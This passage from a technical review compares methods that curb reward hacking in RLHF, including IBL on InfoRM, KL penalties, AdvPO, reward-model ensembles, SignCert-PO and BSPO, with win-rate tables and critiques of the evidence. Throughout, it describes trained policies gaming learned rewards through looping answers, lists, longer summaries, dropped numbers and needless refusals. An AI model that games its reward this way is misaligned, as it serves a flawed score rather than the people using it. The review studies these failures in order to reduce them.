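The per-response average cannot exceed the true worst case, so IBL's form is still a lower bound under the proof's other assumptions. It is more conservative than the pessimistic objective, and the two are equivalent only in special cases, such as when the same weights are worst for every response. For example, the SFT model's average features equal μ, so pessimism about the average adds no penalty, whereas IBL penalises the model's responses by about 11.3γ on average with 128 coordinates.

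The extra caution may be useful. If half of a policy's answers are far too long and half are far too short, their average length can look normal. The errors in the two halves cancel under a linear reward, but people may dislike both kinds of answer. Unlike a penalty on the average, IBL would penalise this policy.

### An earlier penalty on last-layer features

The closest earlier method uses an ordinary reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, take the last-layer features e of a trained reward model and estimate the uncertainty of a response's score as

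b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

The matrix M is the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix that makes it invertible. Like the Mahalanobis distance, this quantity is large for responses unlike those in the data. It needs no second reward model, unlike methods that measure disagreement within an ensemble. Their theorem assumes an infinitely wide network. The quantity also has a weakness similar to the one in Miao and colleagues' third step, because M is built from the features of individual responses, while the labels only provide information about the effect of differences between responses. If both responses shared a feature in every comparison, that feature would count as well covered even though the labels contain no information about its weight.

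Zhang and colleagues used the estimate in two methods. The first subtracts it from each response's reward, as IBL does with its distance. The second, AdvPO, keeps the minimum outside the average and measures the policy's average features relative to those of a set of reference responses, such as good human-written answers. Its objective is essentially Zhu and colleagues' formula with v set to the references' average features, plus a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than penalties on individual responses, which agrees with the two-response example.

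They first tested the estimate in simulation, with 7-billion-parameter Llama policies and reward models, 13-billion-parameter gold models and 30 per cent of labels flipped at random. The gold reward fell late in ordinary PPO training with no KL penalty, and the estimated uncertainty rose as the learned and gold rewards diverged. AdvPO largely prevented the fall in gold reward.

They then trained on real human preferences with a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or the result was a tie. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first method won and lost, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts to summarise.

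| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against PPO | 33.5 / 27 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The per-response penalty, the version most like IBL, did better than PPO on summaries. On dialogue it won 67 comparisons and lost 54, a gap that chance could easily produce. AdvPO beat the per-response penalty on both tasks, but the two methods differ in how they use references as well as in where they take the minimum. On summaries, removing the references alone made AdvPO much worse, so the references may account for most of its lead. The experiments therefore don't show whether pessimism about the average works better than pessimism about each response.

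### Whether the penalty needs a bottleneck

These results are hard to reconcile with Miao and colleagues' claim that a penalty like IBL applies only in InfoRM's latent space, since Zhang and colleagues penalised distance in an ordinary reward model's features and reported better policies. But the two findings can both be right. Miao and colleagues found that individual outliers in the ordinary reward model's space are not reliably hacks. Zhang and colleagues showed that the uncertainty of sampled responses tends to rise with the gap between the learned and gold rewards. Since both can rise during training, this relationship doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimate identifies the hacked responses at any one moment. A noisy estimate could still help on average, though it would also penalise some good answers.

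The pessimism argument doesn't favour InfoRM either. The proof uses the bottleneck only to justify expecting features with a mean near zero, and a reference vector makes that unnecessary. An ordinary reward model usually ends in a linear layer, so it satisfies the linearity assumption better than InfoRM does. If the bottleneck makes the penalty more effective, it does so through the features it produces, and only experiments can establish that.

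### The shape and size of the penalty

The argument does give a good reason for the penalty's shape. If the reward is roughly linear in the features, the plausible error in a response's score grows in proportion to the response's distance from typical labelled responses, measured in units of their spread. This explains why the penalty uses the inverse covariance matrix, and the distance rather than its square.

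This interpretation also suggests a size for γ. Anthropic's collection has about 170,000 comparisons. With 128 coordinates and a reward model of typical accuracy, the standard large-sample 95 per cent confidence region gives c/√2 ≈ 0.05, about half the 0.1 that Miao and colleagues found by tuning. Many of the assumptions fail, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Varying the number of comparisons would be a better test, because the formula implies that four times as many should halve the best γ.

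The proof gives no guarantee for the trained system. Miao and colleagues tuned γ, and Zhang and colleagues tuned the radius of their confidence region, so neither penalty has a known probability of covering the true reward. Even a correctly sized region would cover only errors in the weights.

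## What the policy constraint adds to a regularised reward model

In the 2025 experiments, adding IBL to InfoRM clearly improved the policy's answers to harmful or sensitive requests but barely changed its answers to everyday ones. Adding a KL penalty instead helped almost as much on harmful requests but made the everyday answers worse.

### How the experiments worked

Miao and colleagues started from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each policy with PPO for one pass over the prompts in Anthropic's helpful and harmless collections, mixed about 1:1, and capped responses at 512 tokens. Five of their policies are relevant here. Two were trained against an ordinary reward model, one with a KL penalty and one without. The other three were trained against InfoRM, one with no penalty, one with KL and one with IBL.

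They tested the policies on four sets of prompts: the held-out parts of the helpful and harmless collections, AlpacaFarm, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains unsafe and adversarial requests. The helpful prompts and AlpacaFarm mainly test usefulness, while the harmless prompts and PKU-SafeRLHF mainly test how the policy handles risky requests.

GPT-4 compared two policies' answers to each prompt, then compared them again in the opposite order. The win rates below count a tie as half a win, so 50 per cent means no difference. With Llama3-8B on the harmless prompts, for example, the policy with IBL won 43.6 per cent of comparisons against the policy with InfoRM alone, tied 38.5 per cent and lost 17.9 per cent. Its win rate is 43.6 + 19.25, or about 62.9 per cent.

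### How far the reward model gets on its own

The table shows InfoRM's win rates, in per cent, when it is used without a penalty on the policy. The first number in each cell is against the ordinary reward model alone, and the second is against the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

| Base model | Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.3 / 77.3 | 69.8 / 62.7 | 78.0 / 53.3 | 79.0 / 57.5 |
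| Llama3-8B | 60.2 / 75.5 | 65.3 / 72.9 | 81.4 / 48.9 | 81.3 / 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5 / 80.7 | 76.2 / 74.1 | 79.6 / 52.4 | 83.3 / 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 / 73.7 | 79.4 / 62.7 | 81.9 / 46.0 | 84.1 / 48.0 |

The second set of numbers compares InfoRM, which constrains only the reward model, with a KL penalty, which constrains only the policy. InfoRM does much better on the two helpfulness sets. The two are nearly equal on the two harmlessness sets, with the KL penalty slightly ahead for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. So InfoRM's better scores protect roughly as well as a KL penalty on risky requests, without the penalty's loss of helpfulness on everyday ones.

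These margins are much larger than InfoRM's advantage in accuracy, which is close to zero on held-out helpful and harmless pairs. This can happen because RL pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model overestimates most, and the labelled pairs may not contain such responses.

### Adding IBL to InfoRM

The next table shows the win rate of the policy trained with InfoRM and IBL. The first number is against InfoRM alone, and the second is against InfoRM with a KL penalty.

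| Base model | Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.0 / 72.0 | 50.5 / 61.0 | 61.5 / 52.9 | 61.6 / 52.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 52.5 / 72.8 | 52.0 / 69.5 | 62.9 / 53.0 | 62.6 / 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1 / 67.4 | 53.6 / 63.6 | 60.9 / 53.1 | 60.7 / 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7 / 67.1 | 56.6 / 61.0 | 57.6 / 52.1 | 59.1 / 56.2 |

IBL wins 58 to 63 per cent against InfoRM alone on the harmlessness sets and 50.5 to 57 per cent on the helpfulness sets. The two are nearly even with Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, where IBL wins 28.6 per cent and loses 27.6 per cent.

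Miao and colleagues explain the larger gains by the reward hacking that remains under InfoRM, which they saw on the harmlessness sets but not on the helpfulness sets. For the small gains on helpfulness, they suggest that IBL suppresses hacking tendencies too weak to see. Over-caution may also spread between prompts. Each policy trains on both collections, so a habit of refusing learned on harmlessness prompts could make some everyday answers worse, and IBL would then improve those answers indirectly. The win rates can't show which explanation is right.

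The pattern reverses against InfoRM with KL, where IBL is far ahead on the helpfulness sets but only slightly ahead on the harmlessness sets. A KL penalty therefore provides most of IBL's benefit on risky requests.

### How much KL adds to each reward model

The published tables don't compare InfoRM with and without KL directly, but IBL's win rates against each give an estimate. With Llama2-7B on the harmless prompts, IBL's win rate is 61.5 per cent against InfoRM alone, or odds of about 1.59 to 1, and 52.9 per cent against InfoRM with KL, or 1.12 to 1. If GPT-4's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, dividing the first odds by the second gives odds of 1.42 to 1 that InfoRM with KL beats InfoRM alone, a win rate of about 59 per cent.

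This method can be checked where the tables report all three comparisons. InfoRM and InfoRM with IBL were each compared with the ordinary reward model with KL, and those results predict the win rate between the two. The prediction is within 1.5 points of the published win rate in thirteen of sixteen cases. The largest error is about 7 points, for Llama3-8B on the helpful prompts.

The table gives the estimated win rate, in per cent, from adding a KL penalty. The first number is for the ordinary reward model, and the second is for InfoRM.

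| Base model | Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43 / 30 | 58 / 39 | 76 / 59 | 73 / 60 |
| Llama3-8B | 33 / 29 | 41 / 32 | 82 / 60 | 82 / 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 / 38 | 53 / 40 | 78 / 58 | 81 / 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 34 | 70 / 46 | 84 / 56 | 85 / 53 |

In all sixteen cases, the penalty helps less with InfoRM than with the ordinary reward model. On the harmlessness sets, the estimated win rate of answers trained with the penalty over those trained without it is 73–85 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 53–60 per cent for InfoRM. On the helpfulness sets, the rate for InfoRM is below 50 per cent with every base model, so the penalty makes the answers worse.

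The two constraints are therefore partial substitutes. Both prevent some of the same failures. Once InfoRM has removed most of these, the KL penalty has fewer left to prevent but still holds back useful changes. The penalty also reduces InfoRM's advantage over the ordinary reward model. InfoRM's estimated win rate is 60 to 84 per cent with no penalty and, by the same method, about 51 to 71 per cent when both policies have one. A penalty that keeps both policies close to the SFT model also makes their answers more alike.

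### One coefficient for two kinds of prompt

A KL penalty limits improvement the most when good answers differ a lot from the SFT model's. Giving a more detailed answer to the deer question, for example, requires changing the probabilities of many tokens. For a request to help with a crime, the SFT model may already give an acceptable refusal. Moving away from the SFT model then has less benefit, and the penalty mainly stops the policy from learning a worse refusal.

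The policy trains on both kinds of prompt with the same λ. As in the earlier example of an overrated hack, raising λ to suppress hacks also suppresses truly better responses. If such hacks exist mainly for risky requests, a λ large enough to suppress them needlessly limits improvement on other requests.

IBL depends much less on this compromise because it penalises a response's position in InfoRM's latent space rather than its wording, so the same γ can discourage looping refusals on both kinds of prompt. The win rates fit this explanation, since IBL protects the policy on the harmlessness sets as KL does, but avoids the harm KL does on the helpfulness sets.

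However, the size of IBL's lead over KL also depends on the team's choice of λ. They searched eight values between 0.0001 and 1 and adjusted the choice by hand "to achieve optimal results", but don't report the λ they used or whether they tuned it separately for each reward model. At λ = 0.0001, even a response with a log-ratio of 100 nats loses only 0.01 points, so the policy would behave almost as if it had no penalty. InfoRM with KL should then do about as well as InfoRM alone on helpful prompts. Its estimated win rate of 29 to 38 per cent implies a much larger λ.

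That λ may have suited the ordinary reward model better. Averaged over the four test sets, the ordinary reward model with KL has a win rate of about 60 to 74 per cent against the same model without it, depending on the base model. For InfoRM the equivalent figure is 45 to 48 per cent, so on this average InfoRM does better without the penalty. With a smaller λ, IBL's win rate against InfoRM with KL on the helpful prompts, now 67 to 73 per cent, would probably fall towards its win rate against InfoRM alone, which is 52 to 56 per cent. InfoRM with KL would then lose some of its protection on the harmless prompts.

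The search for IBL's coefficient, γ, covered fewer values. The paper lists 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with 0.01 printed twice, and 0.1 worked best. Testing fewer values doesn't in itself favour IBL, but a single setting for each penalty doesn't show how helpfulness trades off against harmlessness. A fairer comparison would plot the two for several values of λ and γ on the same InfoRM, and could also include a KL penalty with a separate λ for each kind of prompt.

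### Changes during training

Miao and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against its SFT model as RL proceeded. Policies trained against the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty got much worse in the later stages. With the penalty, they remained stable but improved less.

InfoRM was stable on the helpful prompts and AlpacaFarm, but late in training it declined somewhat on the harmless prompts. Adding IBL prevented most of this decline. The team reports similar results for all four base models, including on PKU-SafeRLHF.

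IBL's measured benefit therefore depends partly on how long the policies train. If the policy trained with InfoRM alone keeps getting worse, a later comparison will favour IBL more than an earlier one. The final win rates don't show how IBL would compare with InfoRM stopped at its best point. Early stopping also applies to the whole policy, so if performance peaks earlier on harmless prompts than on helpful ones, stopping at the first peak would give up further improvement on the helpful prompts. IBL could therefore be useful without beating InfoRM's best checkpoint on either test set, if it let both kinds of answer reach their best at the same time.

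### Fewer risky prompts

Miao and colleagues also trained policies with two helpful prompts for every harmless one. They expected less reward hacking because harmless prompts had produced more of it. The table shows win rates from this run.

| Comparison | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against ordinary | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| InfoRM against ordinary with KL | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM | 51.2 | 54.4 |

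Adding IBL gives a win rate of only about 54 per cent on the harmless prompts, compared with 58 to 61.5 per cent for three of the base models and 63 per cent for Llama3-8B at the 1:1 ratio. On the helpful prompts it makes almost no difference. The penalty evidently adds less when there is less hacking to prevent.

The KL results show the same pattern. On the harmless prompts, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model with KL were about equal with the 1:1 mix, but InfoRM won 66.5 per cent with the 2:1 mix. By the same estimate as before, adding KL to the ordinary reward model gave a win rate of only about 55 per cent at 2:1, compared with 76 to 84 per cent at 1:1. Changing the ratio also changes how much the policy trains on each kind of request, so reduced hacking may not explain the whole difference. But both policy constraints became less useful in the setting designed to be safer, as one would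 expect if they mainly prevent hacking.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Miao and colleagues also tested summarisation, using Reddit posts and their summaries for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, RL and evaluation, all with Llama2-7B. GPT-4 judged the summaries from the policy trained with InfoRM to be better than those from policies trained with the other reward models, and adding IBL improved the summaries further.

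This suggests that the benefit goes beyond preventing needless refusals. Summarisation may also suit IBL well because the SFT responses all belong to one task, so the pooled reference is less likely to mix separate groups, such as answers and refusals. A harder test would use one IBL reference for a single run that combines summaries, conversation and code.

### What GPT-4's verdicts measure

The judge was a GPT-4 version from November 2023, which was prompted to give a ranking that most people would agree with. A win on a harmful request therefore means that GPT-4 predicted people would prefer the answer, which doesn't directly show that the answer was safer. For example, a polite refusal and a safe, partly helpful reply might both be harmless, and the win would go to whichever one GPT-4 predicted people would like more.

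GPT-4 is also prompted to rank the two answers, with no mention of ties, so many of the ties probably arose when it changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. Ties make up 38 to 53 per cent of the comparisons between InfoRM with IBL and InfoRM alone, except for Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the figure is 30.5 per cent. If this reading is right, GPT-4 often had no stable preference between the two policies. Swapping the order prevents a consistent bias towards the first answer, but it can't recover a real difference that GPT-4 misses.

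One of the printed examples shows a kind of error that these verdicts may miss. Asked how people discovered that the Earth is round, the team's policy wrote that Copernicus was an Italian astronomer and that the medieval Church believed the Earth was flat. Copernicus came from what is now Poland, and educated people in medieval Europe generally knew that the Earth was round. The paper nevertheless calls this answer the most comprehensive and informative. The other policies also made mistakes, and the one with an ordinary reward model and KL wrote that Aristotle thought the Earth was a flat disc. If GPT-4 also rewards confident detail without checking it, a policy could raise its win rate through such errors.

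GPT-4 also labelled the hacked responses, so the same errors can affect both measures. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers, but this is less of a concern in the comparison with InfoRM alone. IBL made answers shorter on the two sets where the team measured length, so a preference for length would count against IBL there.

Duan and colleagues provide a small check of a newer judge, GPT-4.1, against two human experts. GPT-4.1 gave their BNRM-trained policy a win rate of about 64 per cent against the model it started from, counting ties as half. In the blind test on 50 pairs, the experts gave it 55 and 65 per cent. All three results favoured the trained policy, although one expert called a tie on 6 per cent of pairs and the other on 30 per cent. An automatic judge may therefore be good enough to identify the better policy when the gap is large, but this is weak evidence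 for trusting it on a gap of 2 points.

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a gold reward model in 2024. In their 2025 paper, they tested IBL with GPT-4 instead and reported that no gold score was available. Repeating the 2024 simulation with IBL would show whether the penalty raises the peak gold reward or mainly prevents it from falling later.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

The win-rate tables have no error bars or results from repeated training runs. Sampling error alone could explain the smallest differences. With 800 test prompts and as many ties as in these comparisons, a 95 per cent interval would extend about 2.6 points either side of the win rate. For Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on AlpacaFarm, that interval would include 50 per cent.

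Training the same method again can change its win rate by more than 2 or 3 points. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran their baseline, a KL-penalised variant of GRPO, with three random seeds in each of six settings. The standard deviation of its win rate ranged from 2.3 to 6.5 points. In some of these settings each seed had its own SFT model, preference data and reward model, so the results varied more than they would from restarting PPO alone. The win rates were also measured against fixed reference answers, not against another policy. Even so, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two single runs is weak evidence by itself that one method is better.

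The four base models can serve as a rough substitute for repeated runs. IBL's average lead over InfoRM alone is about 11 points above 50 on each harmlessness set and about 3 points on each helpfulness set. If the models are treated as independent runs, the 95 per cent intervals for harmlessness are roughly 7 to 14 points on the harmless prompts and 9 to 13 on PKU-SafeRLHF, while both helpfulness intervals include zero. The models share their training data and method, so they are not fully independent. Even so, the gain on harmlessness is hard to attribute to chance, while a small gain on helpfulness remains uncertain.

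All four base models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Qwen2.5-7B, which produced the most accurate reward models, had the smallest gains from IBL on both harmlessness sets. A more accurate reward model would normally leave less for a policy constraint to correct, but one model is too few to establish a trend.

### Tests by other teams

Duan and colleagues independently tested InfoRM, but not IBL. The policy they trained against InfoRM, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 67.4 on their ability benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for the model before RL. These benchmarks don't measure whether people would prefer the policy's answers.

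The closest outside evidence on a penalty like IBL concerns AdvPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues that penalises uncertainty in an ordinary reward model's last-layer features. Ono and colleagues implemented AdvPO themselves and compared it with their baseline on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm, using policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A larger model served as the gold judge. The table shows win rates against reference answers, in per cent.

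| Task and model | SFT | Baseline | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 |

AdvPO clearly beats the baseline in one setting, probably beats it in some others, and does worse in one. On AlpacaFarm, the baseline falls below the SFT model, and AdvPO recovers most or all of that loss but doesn't improve much on the SFT model. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that such a penalty can help without an information bottleneck. We still don't know how much the bottleneck adds, because none of these experiments paired IBL with an ordinary reward model.

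Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, also uses the reward model's features to constrain the policy. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses. A response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average reward, and the sign of A determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. They calculate how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to move to reverse that sign:

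Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average. Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the constraint.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training still encourages the response at distance 2, though less strongly, and now discourages the one at distance 10. Like IBL, the method reduces the incentive to produce unusual responses with high rewards. But it compares each response with the policy's other current answers to the same prompt, so its reference moves as the policy changes.

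In the summarisation experiment with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, SignCert-PO beat the reference summaries 60.0 per cent of the time with a KL coefficient (λ) of 0.01, while the baseline beat them 21.0 per cent of the time with the same coefficient. SignCert-PO also did better than the baseline at λ = 0.005, but at 0.001 the gold reward collapsed under both methods. In this experiment, a constraint based on the reward model's features helped when used with the KL penalty but couldn't replace it.

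Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with either KL or IBL, but not with both together. Adding a small KL penalty to IBL might discourage hacks that InfoRM places among ordinary SFT responses, while limiting useful changes less than the KL penalty they used. Ono and colleagues' result makes this worth trying, but they used an ordinary reward model, and KL may help less when the reward model is regularised.

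Their experiments also show how to tell whether a constraint improves on stopping training earlier. They plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the SFT model. The baseline's gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then fell, and even that peak was below SignCert-PO's gold reward at the end of training. The same plot for InfoRM alone, with KL and with IBL would show whether IBL leads to better policies or only keeps good ones from getting worse.

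## Other ways of pairing the two constraints

IBL takes its penalty from the regularised reward model. A looser pairing improves the reward model by some other means and adds the usual KL penalty. Tighter pairings either use the reward model or its training data to determine which responses the policy should favour, or retrain the reward model as the policy changes.

### Conservative ensembles with a KL penalty

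An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They tried three rules for combining the five scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

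Suppose three reward models give a looping answer to the deer question scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.4. The mean is 1.4 and the worst case is 0.4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, (0.36 + 0.16 + 1.00) / 3, or about 0.51. Subtracting the weighted variance from the mean gives a reward of about 1.15 with a weight of 0.5, and about 1.35 with a weight of 0.1. Now suppose all three models score a plain answer at 1.2, which makes its reward 1.2 under every rule. The looping answer gets a higher reward than the plain one under the mean and with a variance weight of 0.1, but a lower reward under the worst case and with a weight of 0.5. The worst-case rule needs no tuning, but it can give a good answer a low reward because a single model scored it too low.

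Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation like Gao and colleagues', with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in the main runs, reward models of only 44 million parameters. To imitate disagreement between labellers, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels. Without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced overoptimisation during PPO but did not eliminate it. With a KL coefficient λ of 0.01, both rules prevented it without visibly reducing the gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required λ = 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

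According to the formula for the optimal policy, λ = 0.01 should offer little protection. A hack with a probability of one in a thousand dominates the optimal policy once its overestimate exceeds about 0.07 points, compared with 1.4 points at λ = 0.2. A conservative ensemble surely leaves some errors larger than 0.07 points. The small penalty therefore probably worked by slowing changes to the policy over the 3,000 PPO steps, and a longer run might still have ended in overoptimisation.

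The team varied λ for both the single reward models and the ensembles, which helps show how much each constraint adds. The conservative rules matched or beat the average single reward model at every λ, and their lead was largest at small values. So a better reward signal allowed a weaker policy constraint, much as InfoRM reduced the need for a KL penalty. For the main comparison, however, the team gave each method the λ with the best final gold reward, which can't be identified without a gold model.

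They also tracked the variance among the five reward models' scores. With flipped labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20 per cent with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some of the models scored too highly. Using four reward models worked about as well as using five, but using three worked noticeably worse.

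### Errors that every reward model shares

A conservative rule can reject a hack only if at least one reward model scores it lower than the others. If all three models gave the looping answer 2.0, the variance would be zero and every rule would return 2.0.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often this happens. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. That gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data, yet two with different pretraining seeds ranked a different answer best out of 16 more than half the time.

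To make the models' scores comparable before combining them, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Without it, one model might score all answers to the deer question three points lower than the others, since adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. That model would then nearly always supply the lowest score, and the worst-case rule would rarely use the others.

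Ensembles of reward models that differed in pretraining did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models chose the best of several summaries, a single model's choice beat the SFT model's summary 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90 per cent for a pretraining ensemble. In RL, where policies moved much further from the SFT model, quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining ensembles. A judge that had not seen the preference data found more reward hacking than one trained on it, so a gold model trained on the same data as the learned reward models can miss errors it shares with them.

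Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After RL, about half of the policy's answers were lists, whether it trained against the whole ensemble or against any one of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

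Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how reward models extrapolate. The scores from an ensemble's members differ near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data they can all continue the same trend. Optimisation moves the policy into those regions. The team recommends looking for methods that measure distance from the data directly, which could help. The Mahalanobis distance is one such measure, although IBL uses it to measure distance from the SFT responses, not from the labelled ones.

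These findings are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, partly because the preferences came from people. In a simulation, a bias towards lists counts as true quality if the gold model has the same bias. The KL penalty doesn't correct shared errors either, since it doesn't depend on the reward score. Eisenstein and colleagues do find the two constraints complementary, because better ensembles gave higher quality for the same divergence from the SFT model.

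### Separate penalties for uncertainty and divergence

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) subtract two penalties from the reward, one for KL divergence and one for disagreement between reward models. They argue that the KL penalty is weakest for bad responses that the policy seldom produces. When the policy samples a bad response that it produces less often than the SFT model does, the KL term raises the reward. If the reward model also overrates the response, PPO will reinforce it. An uncertainty penalty can still apply, because it doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities.

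Zhai and colleagues measure uncertainty as the standard deviation of the scores, which is about 0.71 for scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.4. If every score doubles, the standard deviation doubles, whereas the variance quadruples. A penalty based on the standard deviation therefore keeps its size relative to the score when the reward model's scale changes. They apply the KL term as a separate loss on the squared log-ratio, so it can never become a bonus.

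Running five full reward models takes a lot of computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs that need less, including scoring layers on a shared network, low-rank adapters and averaged weights. Zhai and colleagues use adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. Their five adapters for Llama2-7B amount to 1.25 per cent of its parameters. Because adapters on the same network tend to give similar scores, an extra term in training pushes their matrices apart. The reward model's accuracy on human comparisons was 68.5 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71.0 with ordinary adapters and 72.0 with the diverse ones.

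In a simulation with Reddit summaries and four random seeds, policies trained on the mean score of the diverse adapters still overoptimised. Subtracting the uncertainty penalty stopped this. The penalised policies reached a lower learned reward but a higher gold reward. Both sets of runs used the same kind of ensemble, so this comparison measures what the penalty adds, whereas the comparison with standard RLHF also changes the reward model.

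Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may discourage good but unfamiliar answers. The adapters also share one pretrained network, so the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in whole ensembles could easily occur here. Pushing the adapters apart makes their weights differ, but doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes.

### Keeping the policy within the reward model's data

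Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) trains one network both to score responses and to model which responses its training data cover. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, keep the language model's next-token layer alongside the scoring layer and train the network with

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − α log b(response tokens).

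Here b(token | earlier tokens) is the network's estimate of how likely a token is in the preference data, and α balances the two tasks. The scores were about as accurate as an ordinary reward model's. In BSPO, a token is supported if b gives it a positive probability. But a language model gives every token some positive probability, so in practice the method needs a small cutoff.

BSPO constrains the policy through PPO's value estimates, which predict the reward that will follow a partial response. It updates the estimate for a supported token as usual, from the reward received and the predicted value of what follows, but sets the estimate for an unsupported token to the lowest possible value.

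Suppose the policy has written part of the deer answer and can continue with "apples", "hay" or a token that starts a loop, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and estimated values of 2, 1 and 5. The average value is 1.9, so the advantages are 0.1, −0.9 and 3.1, and ordinary PPO strongly reinforces the loop. If the looping token is unsupported and its value is replaced by the lowest value, −10, the average drops to 0.4 and the advantages become 1.6, 0.6 and −10.4. Once the policy no longer produces the loop, the average is about 1.56 and the advantages of "apples" and "hay" are 0.44 and −0.56, the same as ordinary PPO would compute if the loop did not exist.

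In the example, BSPO eventually leaves the relative values of familiar responses unchanged, whereas a KL penalty or an ensemble penalty would change the reward of those responses too. Dai and colleagues regard this as the method's main benefit. They prove that, under idealised updates, the policy improves steadily until it achieves the highest learned reward possible using only supported tokens. The theorem does not protect against errors in that reward within the supported region, such as a bias towards length.

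The team checked whether support predicts accuracy by comparing responses produced during RL with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of pairs whose responses used only supported tokens and on 58.1 per cent of the others. Part of this gap may come from timing, because unsupported responses become more common later in training, when the policy has had longer to find responses that the reward model misjudges.

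Support for each token doesn't guarantee that the data cover the whole response. A sequence of common words can still make an answer unlike any that labellers compared. Language models also tend to give a phrase more probability the more often it has already appeared in a response, so later repetitions in a loop could count as supported even if no labelled response contained such a loop.

Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and scored it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With all three reward models, BSPO reached a higher gold reward than two conservative ensembles, a method that caps the learned reward, and PPO with and without a KL penalty. Its policies produced few unsupported tokens throughout training, while the number rose sharply in the runs that overoptimised.

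The BSPO paper plots gold reward against KL divergence for BSPO and for several strengths of KL penalty. The KL-penalised policies began to overoptimise at smaller divergences, while BSPO reached larger ones without a decline in gold reward. This suggests that the direction in which a policy moves matters more than how far it goes. The plots don't show precisely how much BSPO gains over the KL penalty at any fixed divergence.

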